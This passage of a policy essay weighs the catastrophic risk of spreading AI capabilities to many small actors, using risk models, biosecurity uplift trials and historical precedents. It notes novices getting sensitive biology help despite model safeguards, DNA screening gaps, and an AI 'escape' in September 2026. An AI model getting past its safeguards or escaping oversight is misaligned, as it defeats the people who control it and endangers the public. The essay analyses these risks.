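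The fourth row is less reassuring than it looks. If each of a million people has a 1 in 400,000 chance of making an attempt in a given year, there will be an average of 2.5 attempts a year. If one in ten succeeds, there will be a catastrophe about every four years, or 25 in a century. A society that could recover from one such disaster in that time might not recover from so many.

Nobody can confirm a chance as low as 1 in 40 million just by waiting. A million people would have to have the capability for about 120 years without a catastrophe before a statistician could rule out that rate with 95 percent confidence. Anyone who accepts premise 5 therefore has to rely on indirect evidence about what small actors want and can do.

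### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument against premise 5 starts with a thought experiment from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

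In the "easy nukes" story, Szilard can't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. The government could close every physics department, but some of the dismissed students would work out why. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people for possessing the wrong materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too poor to build any more.

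Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless society first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and the world can't reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate. People also have diverse motives, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

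A more destructive attack can threaten civilization even if it is harder to carry out. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might escape. If the same team needed a year to make a biological agent that could kill billions with a single release, civilization would probably end within a few years. Premise 5 can therefore fail even if attacks remain fairly difficult.

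Bostrom considers four remedies. Stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, though slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones could buy time. Changing people's motives would help surprisingly little. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because causing a catastrophe with a new weapon might take hundreds of destructive people or just one, and nobody knows which in advance.

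The other two remedies are policing that stops nearly every attempt and global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around their neck, AI monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when someone behaves suspiciously. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. Bostrom acknowledges that the system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. Building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused would carry some of the same danger.

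If premise 5 is false, the most general remedy requires far more concentrated power than any AI company has today, which is a problem for people who favor diffusion because they fear such power. Diffusing a dangerous technology could give governments their best argument for watching everybody. Milder measures may be enough if an attack requires something rare. For biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines.

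The hypothesis isn't automatically an argument for having a few powerful actors, either. Monitoring private citizens would not reduce the risk of what Bostrom calls a "safe first strike", in which a new weapon gives each of two superpowers a strong reason to attack before the other does.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, he objects that nobody has produced a data series showing that the damage such groups do with guns, germs, hacking or similar means rises over time. He also worries that policies designed for extreme and unlikely cases will be bad. The missing trend is decent evidence that ordinary attacks aren't getting much worse, but it is weaker evidence about a sudden discovery, because nobody could have predicted Hiroshima from a chart of explosions up to 1944.

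Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a cheap, simple procedure that would let a person with ordinary education and resources do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen expects someone will eventually discover one if science continues under its present institutions. Whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on what society has already built. For example, a disease that devastates one population may do little to one that is already immune. Nielsen adds that a perfectly obedient AI wouldn't remove the danger, since it could obey a doomsday cult.

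### Two attempts to put numbers on the risk

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, extends the formula for many small actors over time. Let *E* be the number of people or groups able to end civilization, and *P* the chance per year that any one of them does. The chance that civilization lasts *y* years is then

*C*(*y*) = (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*).

Setting this to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(*EP*) years. At the break-even risk of 2.5 percent a year, the median is only about 28 years. Matching the danger from five powerful actors is therefore a low standard if each catastrophe ends civilization.

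To estimate how many people might become able to end civilization, Sotos searched the medical database PubMed for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. The papers had about 1.56 million named authors, nearly 180,000 of whom appeared on five or more. Sotos thinks a few innovations could quickly give 10,000 people the ability. If each of them had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of using it, civilization's median survival time would be about 700 years, but it would have a 1 percent chance of ending within ten years. If a million people had the ability, the median would fall to about seven years. Keeping the ten-year risk at 1 percent would then require each person's yearly chance to be below one in a billion, which Sotos suspects human nature may not allow.

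These times become much shorter if the number of capable people grows. If *E* grows by 1 percent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

These results depend on values of *P* that Sotos assumed, because the search counted authors but did not measure their intentions. Writing papers about genetics also takes very different skills from making a weapon and delivering it worldwide. In the model, the technology never fails once someone uses it, and the number of capable people stays constant unless the analyst adds growth. Better defenses could reduce that number, though Sotos doubts they would arrive in time.

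The model can also badly exaggerate the long-run risk if nobody knows *P*. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a method exists that any of a million people could use to end civilization, and that each of them would then have a yearly chance of 1 in 4 million of using it. Otherwise, no such method exists and *P* is zero. The average *P* is still 1 in 40 million, and putting it into the formula gives a risk of about 92 percent over a century. The correct figure is about 10 percent, because there is no risk if the method doesn't exist. The first-year risk hardly changes, falling from about 2.5 percent to 2.2 percent. Sotos writes that allowing *P* to vary would make survival less likely, which is true of differences between people but not of this shared uncertainty.

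*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives several rough estimates of the chance that a biological catastrophe would cause human extinction. One came from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant put the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 at 2 percent. Another started from an assessment of research on dangerous pathogens. The paper also extrapolates from past deaths to estimate the risk from terrorism and war.

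| Basis | Calculation | Yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 2 percent by 2100 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Pathogen research | 0.016 to 0.8 percent chance of a pandemic, times 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 60 million to 1 in 1.25 million |
| Terrorism | One attack a year, times a 0.0014 percent chance of over 5 billion deaths, times 10 percent | About 1 in 700,000 |
| War | One war every two years, times a 0.01 percent chance of over 5 billion deaths, times 10 percent for biological weapons, times 10 percent | About 1 in 2 million |

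Millett and Snyder-Beattie present these estimates only as first guesses, and the highest is more than 10,000 times the lowest. They acknowledge that the 1 in 10,000 in the second row is somewhat arbitrary. Only the row for terrorism is mainly about small actors.

That estimate uses a power law, in which attacks become rarer by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in deaths. Earlier research put this factor at about three for chemical and biological terrorism, so the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is *x*^(−0.5). With one attack a year, the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least a million people would be 0.1 percent, one twenty-fifth of the 2.5 percent in the break-even illustration.

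Even 0.1 percent is probably too high for the past. The formula assumes that every attack kills somebody, but of the 42 bioterrorism incidents that Millett and Snyder-Beattie count between 1972 and 2014, only the 2001 anthrax letters were deadly, killing five people. If only one incident in 42 is deadly, the estimate falls to about 1 in 40,000. But the record almost entirely predates AI that can help with biology, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that their models leave out technology that would make advanced weapons easier to build.

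The power law is also a reason not to be reassured by a long series of small attacks, because most of the expected deaths come from a few extreme ones. The attacks of September 11, 2001, account for the vast majority of American deaths from terrorism. However, the power law gives some support to Scott Alexander's advice to wait for small AI-assisted attacks before banning open weights. Attacks that kill at least a thousand people are about 32 times more common than attacks that kill at least a million, so the first attack to pass a thousand would have only about a 3 percent chance of also passing a million. This estimate assumes that AI makes attacks of every size more common in the same proportion, which might not be true of a new contagious weapon.

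### When everyone means well

A catastrophe can happen even if nobody wants one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each take some step without the others' consent. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would be such a step.

In the model, each person estimates the value of the step with some random error. If the step is harmful, each person has a probability *p* of mistakenly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one among *N* people goes ahead is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Then *p* is about 16 percent. The chance that somebody acts is about 50 percent with four people and about 97 percent with 20.

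Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they thought secrecy was fueling the Cold War. Other people's caution could not prevent this, whether or not the staff were right about secrecy.

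The remedy is for people in this position to be more cautious than their own judgment suggests. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone should act whenever the estimated value is above zero. If two people can act, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1. A developer considering a release could likewise ask why others with similar models have held back. The reason may be commercial rivalry, in which case their restraint is weak evidence about safety.

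The curse can also make people too cautious. If any member of a group can veto a useful step, the most pessimistic member decides, so requiring every developer to approve each release would keep some safe models from the public. The curse is weaker when people make the same mistakes. Developers who rely on the same safety tests are less likely to disagree, but they might all approve a dangerous model.

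Opponents of having many AI projects make a similar argument about building AI. They compare each attempt to drawing a ball from an urn, where some balls are AIs that share human aims and others are AIs that don't. If each project has a 5 percent chance of a bad draw, and one bad draw is fatal, the risk is 5 percent with one project, 14 percent with three and 40 percent with ten. Unlike in the unilateralist's curse, the risk accumulates even if every developer knows the odds and accepts them.

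People who favor several projects reply that one good AI might save everybody. The project that built it could find a reliable way to align AI and share the method, or the AI could help contain a bad one. If one good AI is enough, a catastrophe requires all three projects to fail, and the chance of that is 0.0125 percent. Three projects are therefore either nearly three times as dangerous as one or 400 times safer, depending on whether a good AI can stop a bad one. Opponents doubt that it can, because people are easy to kill or threaten and defenders have to protect all of them.

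Both calculations assume that the projects succeed or fail independently. If they all use the same training method and the danger is a hidden fault in that method, the total risk stays at 5 percent however many projects there are. Similarly, a million downloads of Kimi K3 don't create a million independent chances of failure, because every copy starts out the same. Owners who retrain their copies do create new chances of failure, though usually with much less computing power than a frontier company has.

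Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, describes a scenario in which a very large number of people can build unsafe general AI before anyone can build a safe version. Bergal thought this could happen if individuals got much more computing power, because small teams were already close behind the leaders and large organizations were poor at keeping software secret. Small teams are still close behind, but training a frontier model remains far too expensive for an individual, so for now the argument about draws applies to a few dozen developers at most, not to the public.

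### Who has both the intent and the skill

The break-even figure of 1 in 40 million is an average, so individual chances can differ from it. The total risk is the same whether each of a million people has that chance of causing a catastrophe this year or one of them has a 2.5 percent chance and the rest have none. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If he is right, a million randomly chosen people would include at least one such person, and premise 5 would depend on how likely that person was to succeed.

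So far, few people seem to have had both the intent and the skill. Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people (one in a million) have the intent, and the 180,000 experienced authors in Sotos's search have the skill. If intent and skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is about 0.2. If AI gave the skill to 100 million people, the expected number would rise more than 500-fold, to 100, without anyone becoming more malicious.

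Intent and skill are probably related, but the direction is unclear. Years of scientific training among colleagues may deter or expose people who want to kill. But someone could also train in order to end civilization, and Sotos notes that such a person would have a far higher *P* than anyone else. The US Justice Department concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory, so a career in science doesn't reliably screen out people willing to kill.

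The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons expressly to cause human extinction, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie. It had plenty of money and several trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks aren't known to have killed anyone. In 1995 its members released a chemical agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Anders Behring Breivik, acting alone in Norway in 2011, killed 77 people with a bomb and guns. Aum came nowhere near its goal despite its resources, which supports premise 5 for the technology of the 1990s. But at least one organized group would have used a better weapon if it had known how to make one.

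People don't act independently, either. Bostrom expects that after one city-destroying attack, more people would think of doing the same. Members of a group like Aum share a plan, and users of one model may all learn the same way around its safeguards. Attacks would cluster, with more quiet years than the formula predicts but also more attacks in the worst years. A health service that could handle one outbreak might not cope with three in a month.

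Because the danger is concentrated in a few people, a developer that monitors hosted access can leave most customers largely unrestricted and look for the rare one who seems to be planning an attack. With open weights, other institutions have to find that person, for example by screening orders for laboratory materials.

### Whether AI supplies the skill

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, so a model that gives good written answers might still be of little help to a beginner. Several trials have tested this with human participants.

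*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two early trials. In one, from 2024, 15 teams planned attacks, some with AI and some with only the internet. In the other, Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 experts. Neither trial found a significant difference. But in Anthropic's 2025 trials of Claude 4 models, people with Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as those without it, and people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high.

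AI helps novices a great deal with work they can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts had at most 30 minutes per question and no AI. About 90 percent of the participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which means many novices were not using them as well as they could.

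The largest trial in a physical laboratory had a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and gave a randomly chosen half access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Both groups could use the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus.

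Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The group with AI got further on average, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

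So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. For the core tasks, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The trial is still good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into capable virologists.

The five people who succeeded without AI did so in eight weeks, with little laboratory experience and no teacher. However, they had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials to choose from, which most attackers would lack, and growing a virus is only part of making a weapon. Still, a persistent minority may find it harder to get a laboratory than to acquire the skills. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that security professionals risk relying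 too much on attackers' inexperience.

The models' own mistakes also held people back. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the conversations from Hong and colleagues' trial and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice. In one task, for example, they recommended the wrong materials, whereas models from 2026 recommended the right ones. This makes the trial's result much less reassuring, because developers can correct bad advice far more easily than they can teach a beginner manual skills. Nobody has yet published a trial of similar size with the newer models.

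Machines may also take over some of the manual lab work. Scientists in Shanghai have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments and run the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that experts built and stocked it, that people had to step in when equipment failed, and that the demonstrations did not involve living cells. AutoDNA therefore doesn't prove that a novice could do dangerous work. But ordering an experiment from such a laboratory takes less skill than carrying it out, so the operator has to check what customers request.

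These trials can help estimate how AI changes *p*, but they don't measure *p* itself, which also depends on intent, materials and whether anyone notices. If AI only made each existing attacker 1.4 times as likely to succeed, a historical risk of 1 in 40,000 per year for an attack that kills a million people would rise to about 1 in 29,000. To reach 2.5 percent, AI would have to increase the historical risk about a thousandfold. It could hardly do that just by helping existing attackers succeed more often. It would also have to let many people try who couldn't before, or make much deadlier attacks possible.

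The models of 2025 don't seem to have come close to this, so premise 5 was probably true of them. It is much less certain for the models of late 2026, and developers who publish weights are testing only whether a new model is more dangerous than those already available. Before releasing its model Beam, the company Reflection ran a small trial in which novices used either Beam or Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that those with Beam scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant and the trial covered only one pathogen. Even a much larger trial of this kind would only establish that Beam is no more dangerous than a model people can already download. Measuring how much the two models add to the risk would also require a group of novices who attempt the task with neither.

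## What the spread of earlier technologies shows

Trials with novices can't yet settle how much harm AI will let small actors do, so people on both sides also appeal to history. Naam defends diffusion by citing printing presses and cell phones, while supporters of control cite the atomic bomb. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* concludes that for powerful technologies with military uses, the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent is an agreement not to spread the technology, combined with norms about its use.

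People can argue for or against diffusion by choosing a precedent that suits them. It is fairer to ask the same questions about several technologies, such as nuclear weapons, dynamite, strong encryption, cheap drones and made-to-order DNA. Did production depend on something physical that a government could control? Who gained most? How much harm could one user do? Did defenders catch up, and how fast? Could anyone have reversed the spread?

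### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 more countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) compares decades of such forecasts with what happened and finds that most were far too pessimistic.

| Forecast | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1957 | Canada, France and Sweden could build a bomb within ten years | Only France did |
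| Defense Secretary McNamara, 1963 | At least eight new nuclear powers within about ten years | China, and Israel in secret |
| The analyst Leonard Beaton, 1966 | Up to 32 nuclear powers by 1995 | Nine at most |

Of the eight countries McNamara named, China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built a bomb, while Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden did not. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey could still write that every country able to make atomic weapons had made them. Yusuf thinks the forecasters focused too much on what countries could build and too little on what they wanted. Many countries preferred American protection to a bomb of their own. A 1963 Pentagon memo described by Knox and Squassoni (2021) listed other reasons to abstain, including cost, legal restrictions and the hope that the weapons would not spread. That hope can sustain itself, because each country that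 abstains makes it easier for its neighbors to do the same.

The credit due to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is therefore debatable. Brookings' *Will Putin's invasion spur nuclear proliferation?* calls the efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons enormously successful. South Africa dismantled its arsenal, and other countries used force or diplomacy to coerce Iraq, Libya and Syria. But if most governments never wanted a bomb, these efforts deserve little credit for the fact that those governments don't have one.

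The need for enriched uranium or plutonium helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, knowledge of how to build a bomb spread early, and about two dozen countries keep some ability to build one. But that knowledge is no use without the material. By contrast, jet engines, radar and computers, which date from the same decade, spread all over the world.

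The record may not last. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the treaty's review conference ended in deadlock over Iran in May 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) still counts nine nuclear-armed states but finds that governments increasingly rely on these weapons. One of its researchers told DW that nuclear policy had changed drastically in Sweden, which was on McNamara's list and later championed disarmament. Forecasters have expected nuclear weapons to spread widely before, though, and have usually been wrong.

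The closest AI equivalent to enriched uranium is the large stock of advanced chips needed to train a frontier model. Published weights have no nuclear equivalent. Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that it is harder to exclude others from AI than from nuclear technology. The nuclear record is therefore a decent precedent for limiting who can train the strongest models, but not for recalling a model that people have already downloaded.

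### Would more nuclear states be safer?

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons would be better than no spread. This is probably the best historical argument for premise 3, that spreading power prevents domination.

Waltz thought wars usually start because somebody miscalculates. In 1914 Germany and France each hoped to win, although both believed their forces were about equal. Nuclear weapons make this mistake much harder, because any leader can see what a few warheads would do to a city. A country needs only some warheads that would survive a surprise attack, not an arsenal that matches its enemy's. A weak state can therefore deter a strong one, and an arms race between them is pointless. Waltz expected new nuclear states to be even more careful than the old ones, since weak countries have more reason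 to be afraid.

If deterrence worked for AI, weaker actors could restrain stronger ones without catching up. That would solve a problem for the founders of OpenAI, whose version of checks and balances needed many AIs of about equal strength. But nuclear deterrence works because the victim usually knows whom to strike back at and the attacker has cities to lose. Someone who attacks a water company with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 may be anonymous and have very little to lose. And an ordinary citizen with the same model probably can't threaten a government with unacceptable damage.

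Waltz's argument also supports broad diffusion less than its conclusion suggests. He was writing about states, and he thought peace was more likely with two great powers than with many. He didn't think smaller countries could change the balance between the superpowers by pooling their nuclear forces. He also opposed rapid spread, because states need time to learn to live with the weapons. Defenders of nonproliferation agree, saying that the rate of spread matters as much as the number of countries with the bomb (Taipei Times, 2024). Open AI models can spread much faster than nuclear weapons, because anyone with the hardware can have one on the day of its release.

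Scott Sagan disputes Waltz's argument in a book they wrote together, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2003). Stable deterrence requires that nobody attack a rival who is still building a bomb, that each arsenal survive a first strike, and that no weapon go off by accident or without permission. Waltz expects states to meet these conditions because doing so is in their interest. Sagan replies that the weapons are in the hands of military organizations rather than states, and that these organizations follow their routines even when doing so is dangerous.

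Sagan's example of a vulnerable force is Egypt's air force in 1967, which outnumbered Israel's by more than two to one. Egypt's dawn patrols routinely ended at 7:30. The Israelis had noticed this and attacked at 7:45, while the planes were refueling and the pilots were at breakfast.

Sagan's examples of accidents come largely from the United States, which had plenty of money and firm civilian control of its military. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the US Air Force put nuclear warheads on nine of ten test missiles at a California base, then launched the tenth on a previously scheduled test flight, apparently without considering what Soviet observers might think. At a base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own authority. On October 28, the air defense command received a false report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit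 Tampa, because an operator had inserted a test tape that simulated an attack. Sagan found that the military didn't change its procedures after any of these incidents.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. If each nuclear state had a 0.1 percent chance per year of a disastrous accident (an invented figure), the chance of at least one disaster in 50 years would be about 36 percent with nine such states and about 80 percent with the 32 that Beaton feared. Waltz could accept this calculation and still favor the spread of nuclear weapons, but only if the extra weapons prevented enough war to make up for the accidents.

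Sagan's evidence also counts against concentrated control. OpenAI's slow response to the escape in September 2026 is the kind of failure he describes. If well-funded organizations with strict rules fail like this, supervision doesn't make a few holders safe. But adding less careful holders doesn't make the existing ones safer.

### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction, but small groups soon used it as a weapon. Russian revolutionaries assassinated Tsar Alexander II with it in 1881, and anarchists went on to carry out hundreds of bombings around the world. Their successes attracted recruits, who carried out more bombings. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) reviews *Power to the People*, in which the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin tells this history.

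The attacks were terrifying but did not kill many people. A bomb at the Liceu opera house in Barcelona in 1893 killed 20 people and seriously injured 50, according to Overland. The Wall Street bomb of 1920 killed 30 and wounded more than 300, by Hammes's figures. The historian Richard Bach Jensen estimated that anarchists killed only about 150 people outside Russia between 1880 and 1914. Explosives have since become cheaper and bombs bigger, but even the 1995 Oklahoma City truck bomb killed 168 people rather than thousands.

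Governments reacted strongly anyway. After Irish nationalists bombed London, Parliament passed an explosives law in a single day in 1883, and the police set up a permanent political branch. In 1898 delegates from 21 countries met in Rome to coordinate against anarchists. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan connect the bombings with the growth of FBI surveillance in the United States. The spread of a dangerous technology therefore strengthened the state, as Bostrom fears, even though the weapon could not come close to destroying a country.

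Controlling the supply of dynamite could prevent some bombings. Of the 1,291 bombings in Cronin's data, the vast majority took place within 150 miles of an explosives factory. Bombings fell in Europe after governments regulated dynamite, but continued in the United States, which failed to regulate it, until the country dealt with the grievances behind them. This suggests that regulation helped, but the United States also had different labor conflicts, which may explain part of the difference.

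Regulation of dynamite could work even decades late because each stick can be used only once. A bomber who wants another has to get it from somewhere, and may have to show a license. Someone who downloads a model can keep using it without going back to the supplier.

Cronin also finds that insurgents rarely use the newest technology. They adapt common things that are cheap, simple and easy to hide. If attackers treat AI the same way, a popular open model that runs on ordinary rented hardware may cause more trouble than the most capable one, and it will not be reassuring that open models lag several months behind the frontier. Somewhat more encouragingly, Kassel writes in *Terrorism and the International Anarchist Movement* that the anarchists were hard to control because they were so scattered, but that this probably also made them less effective.

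### Strong encryption

Encryption is the best precedent for advocates of open AI. In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies could generally export only products with short keys. The usual limit was 40 bits, which allows about a trillion keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit key by trying possible keys on about 120 computers for eight days.

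Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. On the same computers, a 56-bit key would have taken up to 1,400 years to break, and a 128-bit key about 300 trillion trillion times as long as a 40-bit one. Lengthening the key adds almost no work for the defender, but the attacker's work grows exponentially. Giving both sides the same software therefore greatly helps the defender.

The US government opened a criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann, whose encryption program had spread abroad over the internet, but never charged him. It also promoted a chip that would have let officials decrypt calls, until a researcher found a way to block that access. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. The government had no single point where it could stop the spread, because anyone could copy the software and the mathematics was public. After losing in court and annoying much of the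 software industry, it dropped most of its limits on encryption exports in 2000.

Online shopping and banking came to depend on encryption, but criminals benefited from it too. Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key, and the analytics company Chainalysis estimated that victims paid them more than $1 billion in 2023. Police still found ways to read criminals' encrypted messages. In 2020, French and Dutch officers broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and Europol had counted 6,558 resulting arrests by June 2023.

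The old restrictions, which were meant to weaken foreign enemies, also left everybody less secure fifteen years after they ended. In 2015, researchers discovered that attackers could trick many websites into using the weak export keys, which programmers had never removed.

The spread of encryption is a strong precedent for private access to AI of the kind Gladstein's dissident needs, but a much weaker one for a model that can break into computers. Having the same encryption software doesn't let someone read another user's data, whereas GLM-5.3 can help its user fix security flaws or exploit them.

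Another dispute from 1995, which Kapoor and Narayanan recount, may be a better guide to handling dangerous information. After the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed to criminalize putting any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. Such a law leaves most publication legal, which is sensible when the most harm a reader could do is destroy a building, but it would be a poor defense if a reader could start a pandemic.

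### Cheap drones

Irregular forces had some success with small drones before large armies took them seriously. According to Hammes, separatists in Ukraine used drones between 2015 and 2017 to drop incendiary grenades on four depots, destroying hundreds of thousands of tons of ammunition. In 2017 the Islamic State flew 70 drone missions in 24 hours and almost stopped Iraqi forces from moving. The Iraqis could only shoot at the drones with rifles, and usually missed.

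After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine, the weaker side, was the first to gain a lot from small drones. It was short of artillery shells, but volunteers could buy or build a drone for a few hundred dollars that could destroy a tank worth millions. Early in 2025, analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated that small drones caused 60 to 70 percent of the damage to Russian equipment, even though most of them never reached a target.

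Russia copied the idea and had more factories. It also jammed the radio links, and the same institute estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. In 2024 Russia began using large numbers of drones controlled through a thin optical fiber, which radio signals can't jam, and Ukraine followed. Soldiers hung nets over roads and built drones to hunt other drones. A new tactic often gave the side that invented it an advantage for only weeks or months.

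Once both sides had drones, neither could easily move troops or vehicles near the front. This balance, if it was one, did not protect people who had no defenses. A United Nations commission found in May 2025 that Russian drone operators had deliberately killed almost 150 civilians in and around Kherson.

Efforts to stop the supply of drones to Russia and Ukraine had little effect. The Chinese manufacturer DJI suspended sales to both countries in April 2022, but its drones kept arriving through resellers. China could probably disrupt the supply more by cutting off the motors and batteries both armies depend on, but no other government has that control.

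The war partly supports premise 3, because cheap technology helped a weaker country resist a stronger one. But Ukraine is a state with engineers, a military budget and foreign allies, and even its early advantage was temporary. Later success depended on how fast each side could adapt and manufacture.

### DNA made to order

A biologist can type a genetic sequence into a website and receive the DNA by mail. Researchers and drug companies gain most, because they can test an idea without building every gene themselves. But one user could, in principle, do far more harm than any bomber. In 2017, Canadian scientists announced that they had reconstructed horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. The team had expertise and a good laboratory, and nobody is known to have caused an outbreak with mail-order DNA.

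The DNA synthesis industry has tried to combine wide access with control. In 2009, several leading suppliers agreed to screen their customers and the sequences those customers order. The US government issued voluntary guidance the following year, and in 2024 it told institutions with federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, before that rule was well established, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed a law with compulsory screening that December. Seventeen years after the suppliers' agreement, those in the United States still screen largely because they choose to, or because their customers' funding depends on it.

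Under voluntary screening, a buyer refused by one supplier can try another. If each supplier independently catches 90 percent of dangerous orders, a buyer who tries ten suppliers has about a 65 percent chance that at least one will ship. If suppliers shared their refusals, the first to refuse could alert the others. Suppliers did worse than this in a real test. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped.

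Even so, DNA synthesis is an encouraging case for people who want both open models and some protection, because a supplier can refuse an order whichever model the buyer consulted. This safeguard is weakening because laboratories can now buy machines to make DNA themselves, but manufacturers could build screening into those machines too.

| Technology | Physical chokepoint | Who gained most | Harm one user could do | How defense responded | Could anyone reverse the spread? |
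|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium, plutonium | A few states | Destroy a city | Deterrence, but hardly any defense | Sometimes |
| Dynamite | Explosives factories | Miners and builders | Kill tens of people | Policing and licenses, over decades | Partly, because users need more |
| Encryption | None | Businesses and internet users | Steal, extort or hide a crime | Helped defenders at once; police adapted over years | No |
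| Drones | Chinese parts | Ukraine, then both armies | Kill a few people or destroy a vehicle | New defenses within months, then new attacks | Hardly |
| Made-to-order DNA | Suppliers and their machines | Researchers and drug companies | Possibly start a pandemic | Screening, still full of gaps | Partly |

### How quickly technologies spread

AI spreads far faster than the technologies in most historical studies. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn examined 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries. They estimated in 2010 that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that they adopted newer technologies sooner. Open models have caught up with earlier frontier models within months.

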